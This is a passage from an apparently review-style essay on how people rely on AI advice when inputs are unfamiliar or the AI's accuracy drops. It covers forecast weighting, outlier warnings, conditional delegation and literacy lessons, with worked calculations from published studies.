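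A change in overlap matters for more than measurement, because it also changes how much weight the AI deserves. Suppose a person and an AI both make unbiased numerical forecasts, with error variances σ²ₕ and σ²ₐ and a covariance *c* between their errors. The weighted average with the smallest expected squared error gives the AI a weight of:

(σ²ₕ − *c*) / (σ²ₕ + σ²ₐ − 2*c*)

If the person's error variance is 2 and the AI's is 1, the AI should get two-thirds of the weight when their errors are uncorrelated and 86% when the covariance is 0.8. Each forecaster's accuracy is the same in both cases, but the person's forecast adds less information when its errors overlap with the AI's.

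*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tests whether such weights still work on a new topic. The researchers fitted a formula that combined human and AI forecasts on all but one topic, then applied it to the remaining topic. On ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions, differences in how well the formula transferred sometimes coincided with large changes in the correlation between human and AI forecasts. The researchers conclude that this relationship can vary in ways that are hard to anticipate. The difficulty also affects a regression fitted to past forecasts, so it is not only psychological.

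### What six examples could teach

The practice phase in Liu and colleagues' experiment was also too short to give participants much evidence of the AI's accuracy. For example, a participant might expect an AI to be right 75% of the time and hold this belief as firmly as if it rested on ten cases. After seeing the AI get four out of six examples right, they should lower their estimate only to 72%. They would start the test with an opinion of the AI based mostly on what they believed before the experiment.

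The practice examples were also not a representative sample of the AI's work. Liu and colleagues chose them to teach people the model's patterns, so they covered the features that mattered most to the model and balanced the outcomes. This is a reasonable way to explain a model but a poor way to show how often it is right, because the share of correct answers among hand-picked examples may be quite different from the share among cases in general.

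Interviews with 15 pilot participants suggest that people did learn patterns from the examples. One participant had seen examples in which defendants with drug offences had also previously failed to appear in court. When a later drug defendant had no such failure, the participant predicted no violation, partly because of that difference. Liu and colleagues describe this as a wider tendency to focus on a few learned patterns and reject AI predictions that did not fit them. Other participants rejected predictions because the explanation contradicted their intuitions. One of them considered drug offences too minor to count against a defendant.

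This is carry-over from the AI to the person's own way of judging cases, and it can happen without any belief about the AI's accuracy. It can also go wrong independently of such beliefs. For example, a participant might come to doubt the AI on younger defendants but still judge them by rules the AI had derived from older ones.

The experiment therefore tests how people with little experience of an AI respond when its inputs change. It provides much less evidence about someone like the benefits clerk, who has formed a definite view of her software after checking 200 of its answers.

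### Confidence in one's own judgment

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to people's confidence in their own judgment. Their pilot participants felt more confident about professions than about defendants. They thought a biography contained enough information to identify a profession, but that much of what they would want to know about a defendant was missing. On this account, people who read a long biography become confident enough to overrule the AI even when it is correct, while those who read a short one are unsure and turn to the AI.

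People working alone were more accurate on short biographies (68.4%) than on long ones (63.5%), which doesn't fit this explanation well. The explanation could still hold, because people can feel less certain while doing better. A longer text might offer more clues to several professions and still leave the reader feeling well informed.

The group without any AI is a greater difficulty for the explanation based on confidence. It too matched more of the AI's correct predictions on short biographies, though nobody in it could have turned to the AI for help. Matching a correct prediction in this task just means naming the right profession, and unaided people did that more often on short texts. The near-constant overall agreement is also easy to explain. If errors were unrelated, the person and the AI would both be right on 53% of long biographies (0.841 × 0.635) and 52% of short ones, because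 the person's gain almost cancels the AI's loss. That leaves confidence to explain only the small but significant rise in agreement in one group, which did see the AI's predictions during the test.

Other work gives better support to the idea that people's confidence in themselves governs their reliance on an AI. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people adjusted their answers too little in response to AI predictions. They attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own reading of the evidence. They also found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. These results suggest that a person's reliance could change from one input to the next even if their opinion of the AI stays the same, though the experiment did not vary the kind of input.

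Some pilot participants did have opinions about the AI. One thought an AI would be better at judging someone from a snippet of text than at predicting a future event. Such a belief could lead people to rely on the AI more for biographies than for defendants before they had seen any results. But it would not explain a difference between short and long biographies unless people also had views about how text length affects an AI.

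### How new inputs could raise reliance

Suppose a person follows the AI on any input where they think it is more likely to be right than they are. On a familiar input, they give themselves an 80% chance of being right and the AI 75%, so they keep their own answer. On an unfamiliar input, their confidence in themselves drops to 60%. They will now follow the AI if they still give it a 75% chance, but not if they lower that estimate to 55%.

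The same fall in the AI's accuracy could lead people to rely on it more or less, depending on whether they doubt themselves or the AI. People can notice their own hesitation over an unfamiliar case, but the AI may return its answer in the usual format and at the usual speed. Without other information, unfamiliar cases are therefore likely to lower people's confidence in themselves more than their confidence in the AI.

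This gives a prediction for each kind of unfamiliarity, provided that nothing tells people about the change and the AI shows no sign of difficulty:

| The input is unlike what was known to | Confidence in oneself | Estimate of the AI | Expected reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI only | Steady | Steady | Steady, though the AI may be worse |
| The person only | Falls | Steady | Rises, and probably should |
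| Both | Falls | Steady | Rises, though the AI may be worse |

Younger defendants in Liu and colleagues' experiment belong in the top row. A 22-year-old's file has the same seven entries as a 40-year-old's, and it wouldn't seem odd to a participant. Reliance should therefore stay about the same, and their data are broadly compatible with that after accounting for the unaided group. A short biography is closer to the bottom row, because the model had never trained on one and it gives the reader less information. Reliance should then rise slightly, and agreement at least moved in that direction.

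Chiang and Yin's finding matches the prediction in the bottom row, but it is unclear whether this mechanism produced it. Lai and colleagues, who call the result surprising, report its direction but not its size or what participants had been told, and other explanations are possible. For instance, if participants had formed a good opinion of the model on familiar inputs, they might have followed it more closely later in the experiment whatever the inputs were. Greater familiarity with the task, however, could have led them to follow it less.

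The apparent caution in Liu and colleagues' results appears among people working without an AI, while Chiang and Yin's result, as Lai and colleagues describe it, concerns reliance itself. The two studies therefore shouldn't be counted as opposing evidence on whether people are cautious or complacent about AI. An experiment that could settle the question would separately vary whether inputs are new to the AI and whether they are new to the person. It would give some participants a long track record with the AI and others none, and would include an unaided group for every kind of input.

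Such an experiment should also record, for each input, how accurate participants think they are and how accurate they think the AI is. Two participants may follow the AI on an unfamiliar input for different reasons, and only one of them may have overestimated it. For example, if the AI is right 60% of the time, a participant who puts its accuracy at 60% and their own at 50% has judged the AI correctly, and may be following it because they are bad at the task.

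### Newer evidence, including from language models

Three studies from 2026 each vary one part of this problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is relevant to the middle row of the table, where the material is unfamiliar to the person. Participants judged factual claims with the help of a language model and reported how much they had known about each claim beforehand. They reported being unfamiliar with the claim in 58% of cases and having full knowledge of it in only 2.5%.

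People's familiarity with a claim made no significant difference to how often they agreed with the AI, though they said they relied more on their own knowledge when they had some. Both can be true because people can agree with the AI based on what they already know, without following it. People with no knowledge of a claim rated explanations of the AI's verdict as more useful than no explanation, which fits with their depending more on the AI.

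The result is therefore weak evidence against the prediction that reliance rises on unfamiliar material. The researchers did not design the experiment to test familiarity and reported the familiarity data for completeness. The language model may also be accurate on claims that a participant has never heard of. Relying on it more for those claims would be sensible, but would not show what people do when the model is likely to be wrong as well.

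Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, studied questions that a language model was likely to answer poorly. They gave people questions from nine benchmarks, covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and detecting deception. They then selected 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had the least confidence. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers to each of these questions, each with a short explanation, before giving their own.

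People working alone got 28.4% of these questions right. With the model's suggestions they got 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. Weighted by the share of questions of each kind (0.377 × 17.4 and 0.623 × 5.3), these gains contributed 6.6 and 3.3 points to the overall improvement, so about two-thirds of it came from questions the model answered correctly.

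People with assistance were good at accepting correct suggestions but showed little ability to catch errors, even on questions chosen because the model had low confidence in its answers. This was partly because the questions were hard for people too. Liu and colleagues had hoped that people's knowledge would still apply where an AI's learned patterns fail, but for these questions it mostly didn't. Across the full set of questions used to compare people with the model, people were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9%. Even someone who always knew whether to trust the model or the human answer could therefore have improved on the model's 68.9% accuracy by only about nine points.

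The experiment sorted questions by the model's confidence, not by whether they resembled its training data or anything the participants had seen it do. A model's confidence can be low on familiar kinds of questions and high on unfamiliar ones. Participants also chose between two suggestions rather than accepting or rejecting one. The finding applies to unfamiliar inputs only to the extent that they are hard for both parties.

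*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) varied the quality of the advice rather than the kind of input. In an art task for non-experts, accuracy on five trials with misleading advice fell from 51% before the advice to 34% after it. In a dermatology task for professionals, it fell from 51% to 44%. Expertise may not be the reason for the smaller loss, because the tasks also differed.

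The art participants did not distinguish good advice from bad. On average, they switched to the AI's answer 31% of the time when it was right and their own first answer was wrong, and 33% of the time when the reverse was true. The dermatology participants switched much less often, at 10% and 15% respectively, but they too were no more likely to switch when it would have helped.

Participants in the art task who did better on the misleading trials tended to do worse on the 19 trials where the AI was correct (rank correlation −0.42). Their apparent resilience seems to have come largely from a general reluctance to follow advice. The same reluctance could explain findings that people agree less with an AI's wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs. In ICPSR, the groups that had seen the AI also agreed less with its correct predictions about younger defendants, so even if their reliance did decline,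 much of the decline may have been indiscriminate.

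## Warnings, rules and lessons for unfamiliar inputs

People who simply grow warier of an AI reject its good advice along with its bad. To be useful on unfamiliar inputs, an intervention has to help them tell the two apart. The AI itself usually gives them little information to help them do this. *Failing Loudly* (2019) notes that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently, without warning that an input is unexpected.

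Designers can supply the missing information in several ways. The clerk's software could mark each handwritten form as unusual. Her office could limit the software to printed forms beforehand. Or her employer could teach her how AI systems go wrong and leave her to work out what that means for handwriting.

### Marking the unusual case

In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied people who adjust an AI's numerical predictions. An AI may err on outliers, which are inputs unlike its training data, so people should ideally correct it more on those than on inliers, which resemble that data. The researchers expected people's corrections to differ too little between the two. In their first experiment, participants who saw a mixture of inliers and outliers ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who saw only one kind.

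People could therefore correct the AI much better on outliers when they saw only outliers. Their difficulty was changing the size of the correction from one case to the next.

In a second experiment, participants saw a warning on outliers, an endorsement on inliers, or both. The warning reduced participants' distance from the best prediction by an average of 35%, the endorsement by 28% and the two together by 49%. In a third experiment, the warnings and endorsements also worked when the inputs included "fringeliers", whose features lie just outside the range of the training data.

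General distrust of the AI probably doesn't explain these gains. Suppose an AI's forecasts are 2 units too low on inliers and 20 too low on outliers, and half the cases are outliers. Someone who adds 8 to every forecast is off by 6 on inliers and 12 on outliers, or 9 on average. Someone more distrustful who adds 14 is off by 12 on inliers and 6 on outliers, which also averages 9. Any fixed correction between 2 and 20 gives the same average, because a larger correction adds as much error on inliers as it removes on outliers. To do better, a person has to correct the two kinds of case differently, and DiSorbo and colleagues report that the marks helped participants do this. The argument is weaker when one kind of case is much more common, since a person can then reduce their average error by adjusting every forecast to suit that kind.

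In this task the AI's advice is off by some amount rather than simply right or wrong. Correcting an outlier too little is equivalent to following wrong advice, and correcting an inlier too much is equivalent to rejecting right advice. The reported averages combine outliers and inliers, so a 35% gain could include a small loss on inliers outweighed by a larger gain on outliers.

Two marks worked better than one, which is odd. If every input is either an outlier or an inlier and the marks are reliable, a missing warning means the same as an endorsement, so the second mark adds no information. The extra improvement suggests that people infer too little from a missing mark. The clerk might see a warning on every handwritten form and still not conclude that the software is dependable on the unmarked ones.

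Even with both marks, people probably did worse than they would have with only inliers or only outliers. If mixing the two did as much harm in the second experiment as in the first, a 49% reduction would leave participants 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind. The gains also came from a displayed signal, which is different from learning to recognise an outlier without one.

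### How a flag works, and what its false alarms cost

Carpentries Incubator's *OOD detection* (2024), a teaching page, introduces threshold-based methods for flagging out-of-distribution inputs. These methods score how much each input differs from the training data and flag any input whose score passes a chosen threshold. The simplest version checks whether each feature falls within its range in the training data.

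A range check misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. One standard remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how features vary together. If *μ* is the average of the training inputs and Σ is the table of their variances and covariances, the distance of an input *x* is:

*d*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

For example, an AI might value houses by floor area and number of bedrooms, which have a correlation of 0.8 in its training data. A house 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 1.6. A house 1.5 standard deviations above average in area but 1.5 below average in bedrooms has a distance of about 4.7, although neither figure is unusual on its own. If the training data are roughly normal, a threshold of 2.45 flags the second house and about 5% of ordinary ones.

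Those ordinary houses are false alarms, and lowering the threshold to catch more unfamiliar inputs produces more of them. How much they reduce accuracy depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 95% of familiar inputs and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and the person is right on 75% of both. Suppose a flag catches 80% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly marks 5% of familiar ones. The person decides the flagged cases alone and follows the AI on the rest.

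| Unfamiliar inputs | Cases flagged per 1,000 | Share of flagged cases that are unfamiliar | AI's accuracy on flagged cases | Change in correct decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58 | 14% | 90% | −9 |
| 10% | 125 | 64% | 73% | +3 |
| 80% | 650 | 98% | 61% | +94 |

Overriding the AI on flagged cases does harm when fewer than about 8% of inputs are unfamiliar, because most flags are then false alarms on cases where the AI is very accurate. People can't be relied on to work this out. In a medical version of the problem, discussed in Communications of the ACM, people have to say how many of those who test positive for a disease have it. Only 56% of people in an experiment by Cosmides and Tooby solved it, even when the problem gave plain counts instead of percentages.

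Like any cue, a flag means something different when the mix of inputs changes. Someone who works where 1% of inputs are unfamiliar will find that the AI is right on nine flagged cases in ten, and may sensibly start ignoring the flag. That habit becomes harmful if 80% of inputs are later unfamiliar.

The AI can also be right about an outlier. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes a system that detects outliers and automatically hands them to people. One detector it considers, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around the training data, and a setting controls how many training cases may fall outside it. The paper suggests tuning this setting on a small set of cases collected after deployment, because the AI may still outperform people on some outliers, especially those not far from the training data.

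An AI can also fail on inputs that look ordinary. If the benefits office started requiring a second signature, the forms the software wrongly passed would still resemble its training data, so an outlier flag would not mark them.

### Deciding in advance where the AI may act

Even with a flag, a person still has to make each decision, which is impractical when there are thousands of small decisions a day. For such work, Lai and colleagues propose *conditional delegation*, in which people decide before the AI is deployed which kinds of input it may act on. They tested this on moderating online comments. Moderators on Reddit already write rules such as "report any comment containing this word". Under conditional delegation, the rule becomes "report any comment that contains this word *and* that the AI predicts is toxic".

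The AI in the experiment had learned from about 70,000 Wikipedia comments. Lai and colleagues applied it to another 23,000 Wikipedia comments, which were in-distribution, and to 22,000 out-of-distribution comments from Reddit. It did much worse on the Reddit comments, making roughly two false reports for every three correct ones even when it reported only comments it rated at least 93% likely to be toxic. In an earlier informal trial on a Reddit forum, moderators had asked the researchers to switch off a version of the model because it reported too many harmless comments.

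Lai and colleagues recruited 240 crowdworkers, half for each set of comments, and excluded six who failed a check. Participants searched for a word, read comments containing it and decided whether to make it a rule. Each had to choose at least ten words. A quarter wrote ordinary keyword rules without AI. The rest saw the AI's predictions, and some also saw which words had led to each prediction, with or without a list of the words the AI used most often. Nobody saw the correct labels, so participants had to judge the AI's accuracy by reading the comments. They earned 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones.

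The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. On both sites, the AI was significantly more precise when restricted by people's rules than when working alone. The combination was also more precise than the keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit. On Reddit, participants who saw the list of words the AI relied on most wrote rule sets that were significantly less precise than those written without any AI.

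Restricting the AI lowers reliance by design, but this alone cannot explain the gain in precision. If people had chosen a random half of the comments for the AI to act on, its precision would have stayed the same. They must have discriminated between kinds of input, though not between individual cases, by choosing kinds on which the AI was more accurate than usual. The restriction also leaves toxic comments outside the rules unreported, and precision does not count them.

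People had fewer good rules to use on Reddit than on Wikipedia. Lai and colleagues checked the 15 words that mattered most often to the AI's predictions on each site. A word made a good rule if the AI was more precise on comments containing it than it was overall. Most of the Wikipedia words met this test, but only six of the Reddit words did. Two of those six were insults so reliably toxic that reporting every comment containing them worked better than consulting the AI.

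One common swear word was a good sign of a toxic comment on Wikipedia but not on Reddit, where users also swear in harmless comments. More than half of the participants who saw the AI's predictions still chose it as a rule for Reddit, making it one of the most popular rules in that group. It was not among the ten most popular rules for participants who worked without the AI. Lai and colleagues suggest that when an AI performs poorly, its support can mislead people about which rules to write.

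However, although the Reddit comments were new to the AI, participants could browse them while writing their rules, and Lai and colleagues scored the rules on the same collection. The results therefore show what people can do once they have examined the new inputs, not whether their rules carry over. To test carry-over, researchers would have to apply the rules people wrote for Wikipedia to Reddit unchanged. The swear word suggests that some of those rules would do badly.

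A rule can also depend on the AI's confidence in each case instead of the content. In their fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best policy is to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and send the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases. Nobody has to describe the safe kinds of input beforehand, but the rule fails if the AI is confidently wrong, as it often was on Reddit.

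### Teaching people how AI fails

A lesson is the most ambitious of these interventions, since in principle it could help with inputs that no designer has flagged and no rule mentions. Chiang and Yin's *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022), which followed their study of covariate shift by a year, examines how teaching laypeople about machine learning affects their reliance on it.

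The obvious lesson is that an AI tends to be less accurate on inputs unlike its training data. To use this lesson, people must recognise such inputs, which can look as ordinary as the younger defendants' files did, without becoming suspicious of everything new. An experiment on machine-learning literacy therefore has to include both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because an equal drop in reliance on both would mean that people had only learned to distrust the AI in general.

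More information about a system can increase people's trust in it rather than make them more cautious. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave people four types of information about a machine-learning system, and all four increased their trust in its recommendations. They also concluded that skill in mathematics and logic may matter as much as knowledge of machine learning.

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried a more practical lesson. They reasoned that an AI's measured accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform on out-of-distribution data, so people need to learn to examine its answers critically. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. They answered first on their own, then again after seeing the AI's answer, with the ten words that most influenced it highlighted.

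Three of the four groups also practised "debugging" the AI on eight reviews. They marked whether its answer was correct and changed any highlights they thought misleading, then learned what they had missed. The AI was right on four of the eight. Two of the right answers and two of the wrong ones came with highlights that helped to identify the correct answer, and the other four came with highlights that did not. One group saw the AI's better performances first, another the worse ones first, and the third saw the reviews in random order.

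After the lesson, participants were no better at estimating the AI's accuracy or relying on it appropriately, and they relied on it less. He et al. measured appropriate reliance with two rates: how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong, and how often they kept their own answer when they had been right and the AI was wrong. General distrust of the AI lowers the first rate and raises the second, while getting better at telling when the AI is right can raise both.

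He and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI's weaknesses too early and then underestimated it, and that overestimating their own ability may have made this worse. But even a perfectly rational learner could have underestimated the AI after this lesson, because it was right on 80% of the reviews in the main task and, by design, on only 50% of those in the lesson. Suppose someone began by believing that the AI was right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen ten cases. After seeing four right answers out of eight, they should lower their estimate to (8 + 4)/18, or 67%. He and colleagues wanted to encourage a critical attitude without revealing the AI's accuracy, but the examples inevitably gave an impression of it.

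Lower reliance of this kind can reduce accuracy. Suppose a person is right on 60% of reviews alone, the AI is right on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 44 reviews in 100, and the AI will be right on 32 of those. If distrust leads the person to keep their own answer in ten more of these disagreements, chosen at random, they lose about seven correct answers and gain about three.

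The experiment was better suited to detecting a general fall in reliance than an improvement in telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants judged reviews in sets of ten, and the AI was wrong on only two in each set, which gave them few chances to catch an error. The lesson and the test also used reviews from the same dataset, so the test reviews were new to participants but not a new kind of input. The experiment therefore does not show whether debugging helps with out-of-distribution data, the problem that motivated it.

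*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) had found a similar problem with hotel reviews. Its tutorials taught people the patterns that a model had found in genuine and fake reviews. People improved, but only a little compared with what the model could do. The researchers thought this was partly because the tutorials didn't establish the right level of trust in the model's predictions. They also warn that a model may behave differently on unseen data than in a tutorial. Their test reviews came from a random split of a single dataset, so the study, like the debugging experiment, doesn't show how well the lessons would work on a different kind of review.

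An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) found that a tutorial on the fallibility of AI advice had no overall effect on reliance, but that it helped people who had overestimated their own performance and harmed those who had underestimated it. This makes sense if the same lesson could not correct both groups' faults, because the first had been too slow to accept advice and the second too quick to doubt themselves.

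In three experiments with a medical setting, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that simple warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI's biases themselves. This is a worthwhile benefit, but it is different from discrimination, the ability to tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. Because the same warning applies to every answer, it can improve discrimination only if it leads people to examine the cases more closely and they are able to spot the errors.

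More specific information has done better. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people how accurately an AI performed on particular subgroups of inputs, in studies with 225 participants that covered fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. The descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people identify the AI's failures and by increasing their reliance where it was more accurate, which general distrust could not have done.

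These descriptions tell people where an AI makes errors so they don't have to discover them themselves, but they cover only the kinds of input that someone has tested. The clerk would probably learn more from a note saying that her software misreads a third of handwritten forms than from a course on machine learning, but the vendor can write that note only after testing the software on handwriting.

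## Reliance when the AI's accuracy falls or the model is updated

Even a correct note about where an AI fails goes out of date when the vendor replaces the model or the world no longer matches the data the model learned from. If nobody tells the clerk, her only clue is that errors have become more common.

### How soon a fall could be noticed

Suppose an AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, and a person learns the outcome of every case. Each outcome changes the odds that accuracy has fallen. A correct answer multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, because correct answers are a little less likely at the new accuracy. A wrong answer multiplies them by 0.3/0.1, or 3. Twenty cases at the new accuracy would include, on average, 14 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, which together multiply the odds by about 22.

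If an AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the logarithm of the evidence for the fall grows by an average of 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154 per case. Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so an ideal observer needs about 3.0/0.154 ≈ 20 cases to reach it. The true average is a few cases higher because the evidence arrives in jumps and usually overshoots the target.

On average, people give each case roughly half its proper weight. Giving a case half weight means taking the square root of its multiplier. At half weight, the same 20 cases give odds of less than 5 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 takes about 40 cases.

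How sure a person should be after seeing evidence of 20 to 1 depends on how likely she thought a fall was beforehand. If she had put the chance at 1 in 100, she should now put it at about 17%, not 95%. All this assumes that the person is looking for a change. The clerk's software got 188 of her first 200 forms right. Suppose its accuracy then fell to 70%, so that it got 14 of the next 20 right. If she simply added those results to her tally, she would still estimate its accuracy at 202/220, or 92%.

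To notice a fall in the AI's accuracy, a person has to give recent cases more weight. Li, Lu and Yin (2023) describe one way to do this in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, where each result counts for a fixed fraction of the one after it. A higher fraction makes the person's estimate of the accuracy steadier but slower to change. With a fraction of 0.9, the estimate moves halfway to the new accuracy in about 7 cases, but it also varies by about 7 percentage points when the accuracy hasn't changed. With 0.98, it varies by only 3 points but takes 34 cases to move halfway.

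People may not calculate anything like this. Li and colleagues predicted the choices of 245 people more accurately with a model in which trust jumps between three hidden levels. However, the AI in their experiment was right on 15 of 20 cases for every participant, so they did not test how people respond to a fall in accuracy.

People take far longer to detect a fall in accuracy when they don't see outcomes. A person who checks one case in ten needs about 200 cases to see 20 outcomes, and one who checks selectively may never see the relevant ones. The clerk who opens the file only for stamped forms won't learn that accuracy has fallen on the others. Some outcomes also arrive too late or not at all. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the examples of long-term investments and of rejected college applicants, whose performance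 as students nobody will observe.

### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

People who don't see outcomes can still compare the AI's answers with their own. How much this reveals about the AI's accuracy depends on how accurate their own answers are. The table assumes yes-or-no questions and that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's.

| Person's own accuracy | Agreement when the AI is 90% accurate | Agreement when it is 70% accurate | Cases needed for 20-to-1 evidence |
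|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 75% | 70% | 60% | About 133 |
| 95% | 86% | 68% | About 29 |
| 100% | 90% | 70% | About 20 |

People can therefore reasonably judge an AI by the cases they feel sure about, provided they are right about those cases. Lu and Yin tested whether people do this. Their participants predicted whether people at real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. In a pilot study, 315 people had rated their confidence on 214 such cases, which let the researchers pick cases where most people felt sure.

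In the first experiment, 301 people judged 20 of these cases and then 10 on which people tend to feel unsure. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right. The researchers set the AI's predictions so that they matched people's first answers on about 45%, 67% or 90% of the first 20 cases, depending on the group, and kept its accuracy at 70% in all three groups. On the last 10 cases, the AI made the same predictions for everyone.

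People who had seen more agreement switched to the AI's answer more often on those last cases. The difference between the highest-agreement and lowest-agreement groups was about half a standard deviation. People who had seen more agreement also thought the AI was more accurate, although it wasn't. They switched more often both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so agreement increased their reliance without helping them tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

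In a second experiment with 466 people, the researchers revealed the AI's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. This time accuracy affected reliance, and how often the AI had agreed with people had no significant effect. People who learned that an AI was 80% accurate still considered it more competent if it had often agreed with them, but they did not follow it more. Lu and Yin suggest that when an accurate AI often disagrees with someone, that person doubts their own ability and so relies on the AI more.

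A person using the agreement heuristic can miss a large drop in the AI's accuracy. Suppose the person feels sure on half of all cases, and the AI's accuracy is 95% on those and 85% on the rest. If accuracy on the rest falls to 45%, overall accuracy drops from 90% to 70%, but agreement on the cases the person feels sure about stays the same. Lu and Yin warn that people may over-generalise in this way from one kind of case to another.

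When the world changes, higher agreement between the clerk and the software can even be a sign of lower accuracy. If the benefits office starts requiring a second signature, but the clerk hasn't heard about the rule and the software hasn't been updated, their decisions will still agree while both pass incomplete forms. If the vendor updates the software before the clerk hears about the rule, they will agree less often just as the software becomes more accurate.

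People who feel unsure of themselves, such as novices, may keep following an AI even after it makes what looks like an obvious mistake. In Lu and Yin's third experiment, the AI sometimes contradicted people on cases they felt sure about. This lowered reliance among people who had mostly agreed with the AI when they felt sure, but not among those who had mostly agreed with it when they felt unsure.

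### When the AI can argue its case

Language models can explain and defend their answers, which might reveal their errors or hide them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four discussions, the researchers told the model to argue for the correct answer every time with some students and for a wrong answer every time with others. Some experiments also varied whether students learned the correct answer after each discussion.

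The third experiment, with 420 students, comes closest to testing a sudden fall in accuracy. Its fifth question was one the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the model always produced an argument for the wrong answer.

| Model's record on the first four questions | Adopted its wrong answer, correct answers shown | Adopted its wrong answer, correct answers not shown |
|---|---|---|
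| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

When students saw the correct answers, they learned a great deal from four conversations. This helped protect them from the errors of a model that had been wrong before, but left them vulnerable when a model that had always been right first failed, because they could not predict that failure from its record. When students did not see the correct answers, the model's record made no significant difference.

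Jones and colleagues had designed the first four conversations so that the model, regardless of its accuracy, agreed with the student on two questions and disagreed on two, all of which the student felt confident about. Lu and Yin's participants had used agreement on such questions as a cue, but here it was the same in both groups. This may be why students without feedback could not tell a good model from a bad one. In ordinary use, a model that is always wrong would contradict people on things they know more often than an accurate one would.

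Even with feedback, students did not fully adjust their reliance. In the first experiment, students who had seen four wrong answers in a row still adopted the model's fifth answer 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own. By the earlier calculation, four errors in a row are 81 times as likely from an AI that is 70% accurate as from one that is 90% accurate. The conversation itself seems to be part of the reason. In the third experiment, 21% of students adopted a wrong answer after a conversation with a model they knew had been wrong before, compared with 6% when they saw only a single line giving the model's answer.

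Students' reliance on the model started high and fell only when they saw errors, although Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and grow as the model proved accurate. People who never learn the outcomes may therefore keep relying on a model as much as they did at first.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Developers often publish an accuracy figure measured on test data before release. If accuracy later falls, users have to weigh that figure against the accuracy they observe. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) studied this with the same speed-dating task.

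Their first experiment had 1,994 participants and 40 cases. Some participants received no figure for the AI's accuracy, while others were told that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases. All saw the same AI predictions. After 20 cases, everyone learned their own accuracy so far and the AI's, which was always 80%.

Before this feedback, people switched to the AI's answer more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. Stated accuracy then explained 6.1% of the variation in switching. After the feedback, it explained 1.4%, which was still statistically significant.

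That lingering effect is not necessarily a mistake. An AI that is 90% accurate would get 16 or fewer of 20 cases right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% on 20 cases is weak evidence against the stated figure. If the new cases resemble the test data, a person should mostly keep believing the figure from the larger test. The stated figure may therefore have lost influence because people gave the 20 cases too much weight, or because they doubted that the test data applied to the cases in front of them.

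A 90% accurate AI would score 55% or lower only about six times in 100,000, so after such a score the stated figure almost certainly no longer applies. In a second experiment with 757 people, those who saw the AI score 55% then relied on it to about the same extent whether its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. When they saw it score 100%, the stated accuracy still affected how much they relied on it. People thus seem to discard a stated figure, as they should, when their own experience clearly contradicts it.

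In a third experiment, 1,042 people were told that the AI's accuracy was either 50% or 90%, then saw it score 55%, 80% or 100% on the first 20 cases. With this wider gap between the stated figures, however, the stated accuracy had an effect even after people saw the AI score 55%.

The same experiment included a hidden change in accuracy. On the last 20 cases, every participant saw the same predictions, which were right 80% of the time, so the AI had become less accurate since the first half for some participants and more accurate for others. They received no outcomes that would have revealed the change. People who had seen a higher score in the first half switched to the AI's answer significantly more often in the second, whatever the stated accuracy. Their reliance carried over even though the earlier score no longer described the AI.

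Yin and colleagues also looked at how individuals changed after the feedback. The data fitted the idea that people compare the AI's observed accuracy with their own and rely on the AI more if its accuracy is higher, except when it did much worse than its stated accuracy. In that case, people may lose trust in the AI even if it is still more accurate than they are.

### Feedback that changes nothing

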